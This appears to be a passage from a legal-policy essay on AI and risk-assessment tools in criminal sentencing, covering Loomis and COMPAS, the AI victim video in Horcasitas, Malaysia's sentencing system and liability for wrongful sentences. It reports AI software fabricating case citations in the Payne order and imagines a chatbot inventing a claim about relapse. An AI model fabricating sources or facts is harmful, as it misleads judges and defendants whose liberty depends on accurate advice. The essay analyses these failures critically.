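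Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

Loomis's pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report also included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk tools,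 which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision outside.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. He thought the charts misinformed judges. The trial judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his own findings, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores.

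On appeal, Loomis argued that the score violated due process because it relied on a secret method, was based on group statistics rather than on him as an individual, and took gender into account.

The secrecy argument drew on *Gardner*, which a Wisconsin appeals court had already extended to lesser penalties. Loomis said he could not verify or explain his score because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and wouldn't disclose how it weighed the answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the comparison to *Gardner* imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. He could check the 21 questions and answers it listed about his record, such as twelve earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts about him showed the score to be wrong.

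That answer covers the inputs and the output. It doesn't cover the method, and the judge's equal ignorance of the method was no help to Loomis. The dispute about gender shows what this can cost. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it used the same assessment for everyone and then compared men with men and women with women. Neither side could prove its account. The court found a way round the problem by holding that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender in any case. (He had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.)

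The court accepted that a score based on group statistics can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person. It quoted the state corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never been violent. But the court thought a score could still help a judge tailor the sentence when considered alongside other facts.

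The court therefore allowed judges to use the score as one relevant factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

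These limits are hard to apply. Judges may use the risk tools to help decide whether an offender can safely live in the community but not whether to imprison him, and a judge who concludes that he can't has nearly always decided on prison. Loomis's judge had listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation.

The court upheld the sentence anyway, finding that the judge had given the score little or no weight. It relied on the other reasons in the sentencing transcript and on the judge's later statement that the score had made no difference. Loomis had to prove reliance on an improper factor by clear and convincing evidence, which is very hard to do against a judge's own account of his thinking. Yet a judge who has seen a score is poorly placed to know what he would have done without it, and researchers needed thousands of bail and sentencing cases to estimate what judges would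 have done without scores.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She used "rely" to mean depending on the score or placing full confidence in it, and "consider" to mean weighing it with other factors. The distinction works at the extremes but is hard to apply in between, because if a judge weighs the score with other factors and adds two months to a sentence because of it, those two months depend on the score.

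### Warnings and proof

The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use and to include these warnings:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to prevent disclosure of how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classes minority offenders as higher risk;
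- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change;
- the developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The vendor and the press both described the ruling accurately but emphasized different parts of it. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presented it as a unanimous decision that the state could keep using COMPAS, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) led with the court's concerns and the warnings.

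A judge can't use the warnings to correct a score. The same "high risk" flag can be right far more often in one group than in another, and a judge can't work out how often it is right for people like the defendant in front of her just from reading that there is no local validation study. The warning about minority offenders doesn't show her whether to discount a black defendant's score slightly, heavily or not at all. And because every report carries the same warnings, she can't use them to identify a score that is badly wrong.

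The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited studies for and against COMPAS, then said in a footnote that it was in no position to evaluate their scientific reliability. The warnings leave that evaluation to the trial judge, who has less time for it. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, and that the court had then refused a brief from Northpointe over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she added. She would have required a judge who considers a score to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would give the defence something specific to challenge on appeal, though the judge would still have the same limited information.

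A stricter approach is to make the authority that uses a tool show that it works. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five psychological and risk tools that Canada's prison service had used on him. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada rules use of psychological risk assessment tools* (2018), the court held by seven to two that the service had breached its statutory duty by using tools that nobody had proved accurate for Indigenous offenders. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) states that the prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

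*Ewert* concerned scores used after sentencing, which could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and escorted absences, as Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*. The decision was also based on a Canadian statute about the accuracy of information, and the remedy was a declaration that the prison service wasn't obeying the law. American courts have no reason to treat it as binding. Still, the same gap in the evidence led to opposite results. Wisconsin responded to the lack of a local study by adding a sentence to a warning, whereas in Canada the lack of evidence for Indigenous prisoners put the prison service in breach of the law. The Canadian approach seems better suited to a defendant like Reed, because he can't run a validation study from a cell and the authority has the records of thousands of offenders.

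### The case for trade secrecy

Northpointe has a commercial reason for secrecy. If a company publishes the weights it spent years developing, competitors can copy them and counties can use them without paying. A vendor can also argue that defendants would learn which interview answers lower a score. This argument is weak for arrests, which come from official files, but stronger for interview questions about drug use or friends.

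Researchers can test a tool without seeing its formula. New York's researchers measured how well COMPAS predicted rearrest by comparing scores with what people later did. A vendor's best argument against disclosing the formula is that if a tool forecasts well, the court doesn't need to know its weights, just as it doesn't need to know the chemistry of a breathalyser. But such a study measures average accuracy, and Reed's complaint may be that the tool is wrong about him. A tool can pass every validation study and still give him the wrong decile because someone recorded an arrest twice.

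Recalculation is the least demanding of several ways to meet that complaint without ruining the vendor. The vendor keeps the weights secret, and the defence submits corrected or altered answers and gets back new scores. This would settle a dispute about a duplicated arrest in minutes. It would also have largely settled how COMPAS used Loomis's gender. With enough recalculations, an expert could work out the weights of a simple formula, so a vendor might want to limit their number or require confidentiality.

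A court can go further by ordering the vendor to give the model's weights to the defence lawyer and an expert under a protective order, which lets them use the weights only in that case and forbids them to publish them. Courts already handle trade secrets this way in commercial lawsuits. But few burglary defendants can pay an expert, and if an expert does find a flaw, the order may stop the next defendant from hearing about it.

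Open tools avoid both problems. With Kentucky's bail checklist, a defence lawyer could recalculate a client's total by hand. Open tools may also forecast about as well as secret ones. Abrahamson cited a study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A court choosing a new tool can refuse to buy a secret one, and a court already tied to a secret tool should probably at least demand recalculation.

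Publishing an LLM's weights would help a defence lawyer much less. There are billions of weights, and no one can tell from them why the model proposed 14 months. The lawyer has more reason to seek disclosure of the standing instructions that the vendor adds to each request and the results of the vendor's own tests. Reed's lawyer would want to know if a legal product's hidden instructions included "prioritise public safety", because that would slant its advice.

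### An AI video of the victim in *State v. Horcasitas*

A recent ruling on AI at sentencing concerned a statement on the victim's behalf, not advice to the judge. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in 2021 after a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. ABC News' *AI-generated video gave victim a voice at his killer's sentencing in Arizona* reports that she wrote the script herself. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation and spoke of forgiveness.

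Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for the minimum, which was seven years according to NBC Los Angeles' *Road rage victim 'speaks' via AI at his killer's sentencing*. Judge Todd Lang said that he loved the video and that the forgiveness seemed genuine. He then imposed ten and a half years.

On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence. Judges may consider a wider range of information at sentencing than at trial, but it must still meet a minimum standard of reliability (ABC15, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). The court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but rejected the synthetic part because it came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister" (CBS News, *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*). The state and the family had replied that the video was plainly credited to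 the sister and was no different from any other (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026).

In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, a technology lawyer's summary of the ruling, Brown (2026) reports that telling the judge the video was artificial did not cure the problem, because it still presented the sister's words as the victim's. The court couldn't determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on it and that this reliance made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

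The ruling may be overturned. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reported on 30 October that prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court, and no new sentence has been reported since.

If other courts apply the same reasoning to advice, LLM summaries seem more vulnerable to challenge than risk scores. A score at least has studies behind it and doesn't attribute to anyone something they didn't say. But an LLM might summarize Reed's interview by describing him as unrepentant when he had only told the probation officer that he couldn't remember much of that afternoon. The judge would then be sentencing him partly for an attitude the software made up. Unlike an "AI-generated" label, a link from each claim to the page it came from would help her find the invented part.

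The Arizona court was also more willing than the Wisconsin court to act on an influence it couldn't measure. Lang had openly praised the video, and the appeal court didn't need to know how many months it had added. Loomis's judge had also cited the score openly, but his later assurance helped to save the sentence. When the effect of advice can't be isolated in a single case, the Arizona approach is fairer to the defendant. But judges may also learn from it not to mention the advice, which would leave the defence very little to appeal with. That is a good reason to make disclosure automatic, whether or not the judge refers to the advice.

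A lawyer who first sees a piece of evidence when it is played in court has only a few minutes to work out what is wrong with it. Horcasitas's appeal lawyer argued that he'd had no meaningful chance to rebut the video. The family's lawyers said Arizona law didn't require them to disclose it in advance, and prosecutors said they hadn't known what form the statement would take. Horcasitas's trial lawyer did not object at the hearing, so the appeal court reviewed the case only for fundamental error.

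### When a judge consults a chatbot in private

A judge can get LLM advice without anybody else in the case knowing. Suppose Reed's judge types the facts into a chatbot the evening before the hearing and asks what sentence Reed should get. The chatbot proposes 14 months and adds that heroin users with his record nearly always relapse. Reed's lawyer has none of the five things he needs to challenge this advice, starting with notice that the judge asked for it.

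Judges talk to colleagues and clerks in private without disclosing those conversations to the defence. Asking a chatbot to explain a statute is comparable, because Reed's lawyer can read the statute and argue about its meaning. But the relapse claim is a factual one about people like Reed, and under the principle in *Gardner* he should have a chance to deny or explain it. The figure of 14 months is closer to an opinion, but it can anchor the judge whether or not she agrees with it. A workable rule would require disclosure whenever a judge gives an AI system facts from the case, or receives from it a forecast, a proposed sentence or a factual claim that bears on the defendant.

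Enforcing such a rule is harder, since the judge may be the only witness. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alford v. Florida* (1978) recounts that, after *Gardner*, Florida's highest court asked a trial judge whether he had based a death sentence on information that the defendant didn't know about. He replied that he had not. The procedure depended on the judge's honesty and his memory of what had influenced him.

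Arizona's Supreme Court has declined to ban judges from using AI, but has asked a committee to recommend standards, with a status report due by 1 March 2027. Phoenix New Times reports that each justice already has a ChatGPT licence, and that the chief justice uses it to turn published opinions into scripts for the public. That use comes after the court has decided the case, so it doesn't affect anyone's sentence.

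Courts could make private advice easier to trace by giving judges an official account that saves every exchange and adds those about a pending case to the case file. A judge could still use her own phone, but she would be breaking a clear rule. If the exchange about Reed were in the file ten days before the hearing, his lawyer could ask where the claim about relapse came from, and could ask the same model the same question with the clinic's letter attached.

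## Making and recording the judge's own decision

After Reed's lawyer has responded to the advice, the judge has to choose a sentence and give reasons for it. Many rules require a human to do this. But an appeal court can't observe her thinking, so it has to rely mostly on what she put on the record to determine whether she followed such a rule.

### Rules that reserve the decision to a human

Under Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act, AI tools can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duty by itself. The duties come from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 8 covers systems that help a judicial authority interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to a particular case.

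The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that drafts the reasoning of a judgment and one that finds similar past cases and suggests an outcome based on them. Keyword searches of case law and tools that only polish the judge's prose fall outside the strict rules. The Commission assesses a combined system as a whole, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by describing a sentencing advisor as several separate, harmless modules.

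The supplier still has these obligations when a judge makes the final decision. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Systems that perform minor tasks can be exempt, but CCBE (2025), which represents European bars and law societies, points out that the exemptions never apply to an Annex III system that profiles people. A risk score calculated from Reed's age and record would almost certainly count as profiling.

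*Article 14* requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These are abilities, which a judge may have without using. Suppose Reed's judge has the power to override the advice and has attended a training session on automation bias, but adopts 14 months without opening the file. It would be hard to show a breach of Article 14, because the file would contain no record of what she was aware of. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of this duty, discusses how hard it is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For a judge with thirty cases to hear, workload is part of that context.

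These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them days before they were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III.

Other countries have adopted the same principle in different legal forms. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions, which are policy directions to the lower courts rather than a statute. Under them, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, and its output is for reference only. Colombia's Constitutional Court applied the principle in ruling T-323 of 2024, which concerned a judge who had used ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical costs. The court found that the chatbot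 had not replaced the judge, because he had reached his decision and worked out the reasons for it before consulting it. That finding depended on the order of events, which a court can check only if somebody has recorded it.

American judges can also draw on *AI for Judges*, a think-tank framework with no legal force. In it, Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2021) ask whether an AI system is augmenting, informing or supplanting a human decision. They describe a "centaur's dilemma", in which the more control a human exerts when using the system, the less the human gains from its speed. A court that buys an AI advisor to save time will spend some of that time checking its advice.

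### The sentencing system in Sabah and Sarawak

Malaysia has used AI to recommend specific sentences since February 2020, when a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first consulted a system that the judiciary had developed with a Sarawak technology company. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) calls it both the Artificial Intelligence Sentencing System and the Artificial Intelligence in Court System. According to Malay Mail's *In a local first, Sabah court gives out sentence assisted by AI* (2020), the system at first covered drug possession and rape, and drew on court records from 2014 to 2019.

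The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the first hearing step by step. Christopher Divingson Moinol, 26 and unemployed, pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, and the prosecution asked for custody. The magistrate opened the system only after hearing both requests, on a screen the whole court could see. She typed in the weight of the drug and Moinol's previous convictions, occupation, marital status and age, then clicked a button. The system recommended nine months in prison, "based on a higher estimated probability of 52.56%". She asked Moinol whether he still wanted to plead guilty and invited both sides to respond to the advice. Neither side changed its position, and she imposed nine months.

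Much of this compares well with a private chatbot session the evening before. The defence saw the inputs and the output and had a chance to respond, though only for a few minutes. But the magistrate didn't commit to a sentence before clicking the button, so nobody can say whether she would have chosen nine months anyway.

Her explanation, as reported, also didn't cover what the 52.56% measured. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about the system's components from what a judgment disclosed, and they introduce two standard methods, linear and logistic regression. Linear regression could produce a number of months. Logistic regression estimates the probability of one outcome out of two, which here might be prison as opposed to something milder. It adds up the weighted inputs to a total $z$ and converts that total into a probability:

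$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the system worked that way, which is a guess, a probability of 52.56% corresponds to a $z$ of about 0.10, where zero is an even split. Any change to the inputs that lowered $z$ by slightly more than 0.10 would have tipped the advice away from prison. Hamid could have asked the magistrate to change "unemployed" to "employed" and click again to see whether the advice changed. The two lawyers were arguing about whether to send the defendant to prison at all, and if the guess is right, the screen showed "nine months" when the software had calculated that prison and its alternative were almost equally likely.

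### What happens when magistrates depart from the advice

Hamid objected in another case that day. His client, Denis Modili, had pleaded guilty to possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine and was already serving eight months for drug use. Hamid argued that the tool breached the constitutional guarantees of liberty and equality. He said the court could ignore the recommendation, but added, "I am afraid it might influence the decision." He asked for a sentence of less than five months. The system recommended ten months, and the magistrate imposed twelve.

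The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026) follows this case and two later ones through the courts.

| Case | Offence | Advice | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moinol (2020) | 0.16 g methamphetamine | 9 months | 9 months | None reported |
| Modili (2020) | 0.01 g methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced it without explanation |
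| Adrian Kheung (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| Sukerdi (2025) | 0.07 g methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld it |

Both times the magistrate departed from the system's advice, she was harsher than it recommended. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a person who is free to reject the advice won't necessarily be more lenient. In Modili's case, she may have started from the system's ten months and added two.

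The system also recommended a month more for Modili than for Moinol, although Modili had a sixteenth of the drugs. His record might explain the difference, since he was already in prison for a drug offence. A judge who wanted to rely on the ten-month recommendation would need to know whether it does.

Even the list of inputs is uncertain. GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists gender and past acquittals among them, but The Sun mentions neither. "Acquittals" may be a mistake for "convictions". If it isn't, the system takes account of charges a court cleared the defendant of, and a defence lawyer would want to challenge that.

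Malaysia began extending the system to Peninsular Malaysia in July 2021. The magistrate enters much the same facts and gets a range, which the software derives from sentences passed in Sabah and Sarawak. A court in Kuala Lumpur that follows the range closely therefore adopts the sentencing practices of courts in those two states. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reported that the authorities hoped to finish the nationwide trial that April. The system has not been abandoned since. In 2025, the High Court dealt with an appeal in *Sukerdi* against a sentence that matched the system's recommendation.

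As of July 2026, Malaysia had no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings, and the government describes the system as a "non-binding guideline for judges". Existing codes of ethics require magistrates to be independent and diligent. The Oxford Institute thinks this could mean assessing the facts themselves and checking the system's output before relying on it. Malaysia hasn't formally adopted UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for AI in courts. The government expected to introduce an AI bill in the second half of 2026, but its published plans contain nothing about criminal procedure.

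Some Chinese courts have used software that compares a judge's draft sentence with sentences in similar past cases. If the gap is large, the program warns the judge and, in some versions, a supervisor too. This ensures that the judge reaches a provisional sentence before the software responds. But a judge who is warned that her 8-month sentence is well below the norm has in effect received a recommendation to increase it, and ignoring the warning takes some courage if her supervisor gets it too.

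### From a provisional sentence to a recorded one

A court can combine the better parts of these arrangements in a short procedure:

1. The judge reads the file, hears both sides and enters a provisional sentence with a sentence or two of reasons. The court's system saves the entry with the time and only then opens the advice.
2. She reads the advice and notes where it differs from her view.
3. She, or a clerk, finds the page of the file that supports each factual claim in the advice and looks up every legal authority it cites. If nobody can find the support, she disregards the point.
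4. She decides, and is free to keep her provisional sentence or change it.
5. She records the provisional sentence, the advice and the final sentence, with the points she accepted or rejected and why.

The evidence for setting a provisional sentence first is indirect and comes from research on bail and anchoring. Doing so does, however, create a record that would otherwise not exist. The other steps are mostly what careful judges already do with a probation officer's report.

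Suppose the advice for Reed is the chatbot's 14 months, with the same claim about relapse, and also mentions that the stolen jewellery included a ring the owner had inherited from her mother. Adequate reasons might read as follows:

> I had settled on 8 months before I saw the system's advice, which is 14. I disregard the claim in the advice that heroin users with Mr Reed's record nearly always relapse, because it has no source and neither lawyer has found one. The advice also includes the ring, which is on page 6 of the file and which I had missed. I add one month because the police have not recovered the ring and the owner cannot replace it. I have considered a community order so that Mr Reed could start treatment in two weeks, but he committed this burglary while serving an earlier community order for theft, and I am not prepared to make another. The clinic will keep a place for him. The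 sentence is 9 months.

Reed's lawyer might reply that nobody offered Reed any treatment under the earlier order, so its failure is weak evidence of how he would do at the clinic. He can argue this on appeal because the judge has told him the deciding reason for her sentence. With the recommendation removed, the passage still gives reasons for custody and for the added month, though it could explain more about how she first reached 8 months.

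Compare a version that only repeats the advice:

> I have considered the pre-sentence report, both lawyers' submissions and the system's advice, which I am not bound to follow. Mr Reed has a bad record, a serious addiction and a high risk of relapse. In my own judgment, 14 months is the appropriate sentence.

This sounds judicial, but it could apply to several hundred other burglars. It doesn't mention the clinic or the ring, or explain why the sentence is 14 months instead of 10. It is also worse than writing only "the system recommended 14 months", because it presents the software's unsourced claim about relapse as the judge's own finding. The words "in my own judgment" add nothing that an appeal court could check.

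In The Sun's report, the magistrate in Moinol's case explained about as little: "After hearing from both parties and recommendation by AI, I hereby imposed nine months". The report may have left out fuller reasons, but if the magistrate gave no others, Moinol couldn't tell why he got prison instead of a bond.

The record shouldn't take long to write, but checking the AI's advice might. A risk score has few facts to check, while an LLM's three-page argument may contain dozens, with a citation in every paragraph. A court that doesn't have time to check them would do better to leave the argument out of its routine cases than to have judges skip step 3.

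At this stage, AI could also compare the judge's finished draft with the case file and list facts the draft doesn't appear to address, which is one of the Commission's examples. Such a program could alert Reed's judge that her draft never mentions the clinic's letter. The Commission would exempt it from the high-risk rules as long as it doesn't suggest how to interpret or weigh the letter. That seems right, since the program gives the judge more to consider without giving her a number.

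### False citations in Hannah Payne's case

A recent case from Georgia shows what happens when nobody carries out step 3. Hannah Payne is serving life plus 13 years for the murder and false imprisonment of Kenneth Herring, whom she had followed after a traffic crash in 2019. She asked for a new trial and, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Supreme Court hears oral arguments in Hannah Payne appeal*, argued that her lawyer had failed to request jury instructions on citizen's arrest and the defence of others. The ruling on her request was not a sentencing decision, but a trial judge could sign a sentencing order in the same way.

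Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to help write the state's briefs against the request. She also used it to help draft a proposed order denying the request, for the judge to sign. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order. The trial court issued the order in September 2025, with citations to cases that don't exist and to real cases that don't support the points they were cited for.

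The justices of the Supreme Court of Georgia raised the problem themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that they waited until both sides had finished their oral arguments in March 2026 to ask Leslie whether the state had prepared the citations. She replied that she didn't believe so, and that someone had revised her order. In an affidavit nine days later, she acknowledged that the software had generated citations and that she hadn't verified them.

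In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, decided on 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her office. It also vacated the trial court's order and told the trial court to issue a new one, which neither side's lawyers may prepare. Two justices dissented, but only from the admonishment of the district attorney. The court did not decide Payne's arguments because the justices had spent their time on the citations.

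Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* reports that Leslie had maintained the errors didn't change the state's legal position. She may have been right, but the Georgia justices vacated the order without deciding whether the result would have been the same. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, by contrast, accepted a similar assurance from the trial judge. The Georgia approach makes sense for an order like this because, if its legal authorities are invented, the appeal court has no reasoning by the trial judge to review, and guessing what he would have written is a poor substitute.

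The judge in Payne's case may never have used AI. The false citations came from the prosecutor's software, and the judge made them the court's own by issuing the order. A rule that governs only how judges use AI would not have covered this. The EU's rule might not cover it either. Cuatrecasas (2026), another law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority, although a prosecutor who drafts the court's order arguably does. The Georgia justices "strongly encourage" trial courts to review proposed orders on the assumption that AI may have helped to write them. This advice is not binding, and a judge who ignores it will usually face no consequences unless a citation turns out to be false.

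### What an appeal court can and can't see

False citations are the easiest failure to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look them up. An appeal court can also compare the judge's factual findings with the file, check that she applied the right guideline, and see whether she answered the main arguments. If the court has saved the AI's advice, it can compare the advice with the judge's written reasons and find the paragraphs she copied.

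An appeal court can't tell from a judge's written reasons whether they produced the sentence. In *Sukerdi*, the defendant complained that the ten months the AI recommended were excessive. The High Court answered that the magistrate had "correctly applied the relevant principles of sentencing" and had taken all the relevant considerations into account. That may well be true, but a magistrate who accepted ten months at a glance and then wrote down the relevant principles could have produced the same judgment.

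The difficulty is one of evidence. Let $r$ be the written reasons. An appeal court wants to compare two possibilities, that the judge decided for herself and that she adopted the advice:

$$\frac{P(\text{own} \mid r)}{P(\text{adopted} \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid \text{own})}{P(r \mid \text{adopted})} \times \frac{P(\text{own})}{P(\text{adopted})}$$

Reasons help only if the first fraction on the right is well above 1, which means that a judge who merely adopted the advice would seldom have written them. Three fluent pages used to be reasonable evidence of work, but they are now very weak evidence because an LLM can write them in seconds. The remark about the ring is better evidence. If judges make that kind of specific correction in 30% of cases when they decide for themselves and in 3% when they don't (both figures are invented), finding one multiplies the odds that the judge made the decision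 by ten. Such corrections would be weaker evidence if judges began asking the LLM to include a few plausible ones, so the saved exchanges matter here as well.

If a court records the provisional sentence, the advice and the final sentence, it can calculate $\lambda$, the fraction of the distance from the provisional sentence to the advice that the judge moved. For Reed this is $(9-8)/(14-8)$, or about 0.17, and the judge has explained the move. If an auditor found that another judge moved by around 0.5 in nearly every case, whatever the advice contained, that judge would appear to be splitting the difference out of habit. The auditor couldn't detect this from override rates, nor could an appeal court from a single case, so somebody would have to collect the figures and review them regularly.

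This measure relies on the judge entering an honest provisional sentence. A judge who has learned to guess the recommendations, as the one in Dane County may have done, could move her provisional sentence towards the advice without noticing. She could also enter the first number she thinks of to open the advice. The time stamp shows when she entered the number but not how much thought she gave it, though an auditor might notice provisional sentences entered ten seconds after the file was opened.

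Appeal courts could also respond more fully to the reasons judges record. In Modili's case, the magistrate explained the extra two months as a message to offenders and would-be offenders. The High Court then cut the sentence without explanation. It may have thought that twelve months was too long for 0.01 grams, that the magistrate needed a better reason to exceed the advice, or that the system shouldn't have been used in court at all. Magistrates in Sabah can't tell which from the decision, and Hamid, who had appealed partly to find out whether the tool was constitutional, didn't get an explanation either.

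## Who answers for a wrongful sentence

The High Court corrected Modili's sentence but did not answer for it. When an AI advisor contributes to a wrongful sentence, the judge, the state, the vendor and the lawyers can each be responsible in one sense but not in another.

### Kinds of responsibility

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) distinguishes eight notions of responsibility, from having a task to owing compensation. Four matter most after a wrongful sentence.

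Causal contribution is the simplest kind of responsibility. Something contributed to a wrongful sentence if the sentence would have been different without it. Software can be a cause in this sense, just as a faulty brake can be a cause of a crash.

Moral blame requires more than contributing to a wrongful sentence. Lima and colleagues trace two further conditions back to Aristotle: the person acted freely and understood what they were doing. A probation officer who copies a false conviction from a police database has contributed to the sentence, but whether she is to blame depends on whether she had reason to doubt the entry.

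Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) sets out the political scientist Mark Bovens's influential definition of accountability, a closely related idea. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A judge's main forum is the appeal court. People can be answerable without being to blame, as when the new head of a probation service has to explain an error her staff made before she arrived.

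Liability is exposure to damages, discipline or punishment, and it does not always fall on the person at fault. An employer who did nothing wrong can owe damages for an employee's carelessness, while a careless judge may owe none.

One party's blame for a wrongful sentence also doesn't reduce another's. If a vendor hides a defect and the judge never opens the file, both may be fully to blame.

### The judge

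The judge has the most control over the sentence. She can reject the advice, ask where a claim came from or adjourn the hearing. If she has time, she can find out what a score measures and what the file contains, but she can't discover a fault in software whose workings are secret.

The defendant's remedy is an appeal, which can change the sentence but does not penalise the judge. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without a hearing. It held that he was immune from damages because he had acted as a judge. Passing a sentence is a much more ordinary judicial act than approving a sterilisation. The usual justification for immunity is that if every losing party could sue, fear of a lawsuit would influence judges' decisions.

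A judge is unlikely to be disciplined for a wrong decision. The US federal complaints procedure excludes complaints about the merits of a ruling, so a complaint would have to concern the judge's conduct, such as letting software decide her cases. *AI in the Courts* (2025), by the retired judge Brian MacKenzie, describes a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion because it cited cases that don't exist. A staff member had reportedly used an AI tool to help draft it. The judge received no formal sanction. By contrast, two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited six invented cases had to pay $5,000.

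### The court or state that bought the tool

Unlike any single judge, the public agency that bought the AI advisor controls which product is used, whether it is tested locally, how its advice is presented and how many cases are listed each day. An agency that never tested the advisor locally can hardly excuse itself by saying it didn't know the error rate.

Getting damages from the government for a wrongful sentence is difficult. The main US civil rights statute doesn't allow damages claims against a state. A county can be liable if its own policy caused a constitutional violation, which might cover a county that kept using a tool it knew to be faulty. But under *Heck v. Humphrey* (1994), a prisoner generally has to get the sentence set aside before claiming damages for it.

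Compensation schemes don't close this gap. Lima and colleagues noted in 2021 that at least 21 US states paid nothing to people who had gone to prison after a wrongful conviction. The schemes that do exist are mostly for innocent people, so they usually exclude someone who committed the crime but served too long.

### The developer or vendor

The company that makes the tool controls its design, cut-offs and updates, and it can know about faults that no court could find. It has much less control over the facts an officer enters or how a judge reads the result.

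One of the few rulings on a company's liability came in a suit brought by a victim's family rather than a defendant. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment because a New Jersey court had released her son's alleged killer days before the murder. She relied on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took every care. Judge Krause, writing for a federal appeals court, held that the assessment isn't a "product" under New Jersey law. Rodgers had not disputed that the foundation didn't distribute it commercially, and the court did not consider a formula even remotely like a physical object.

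The opinion isn't binding precedent, and it would give less protection to companies that sell their tools. Northpointe, for example, sells COMPAS, so it couldn't argue that the tool isn't distributed commercially. The opinion also doesn't settle whether a defendant could sue a vendor for ordinary negligence.

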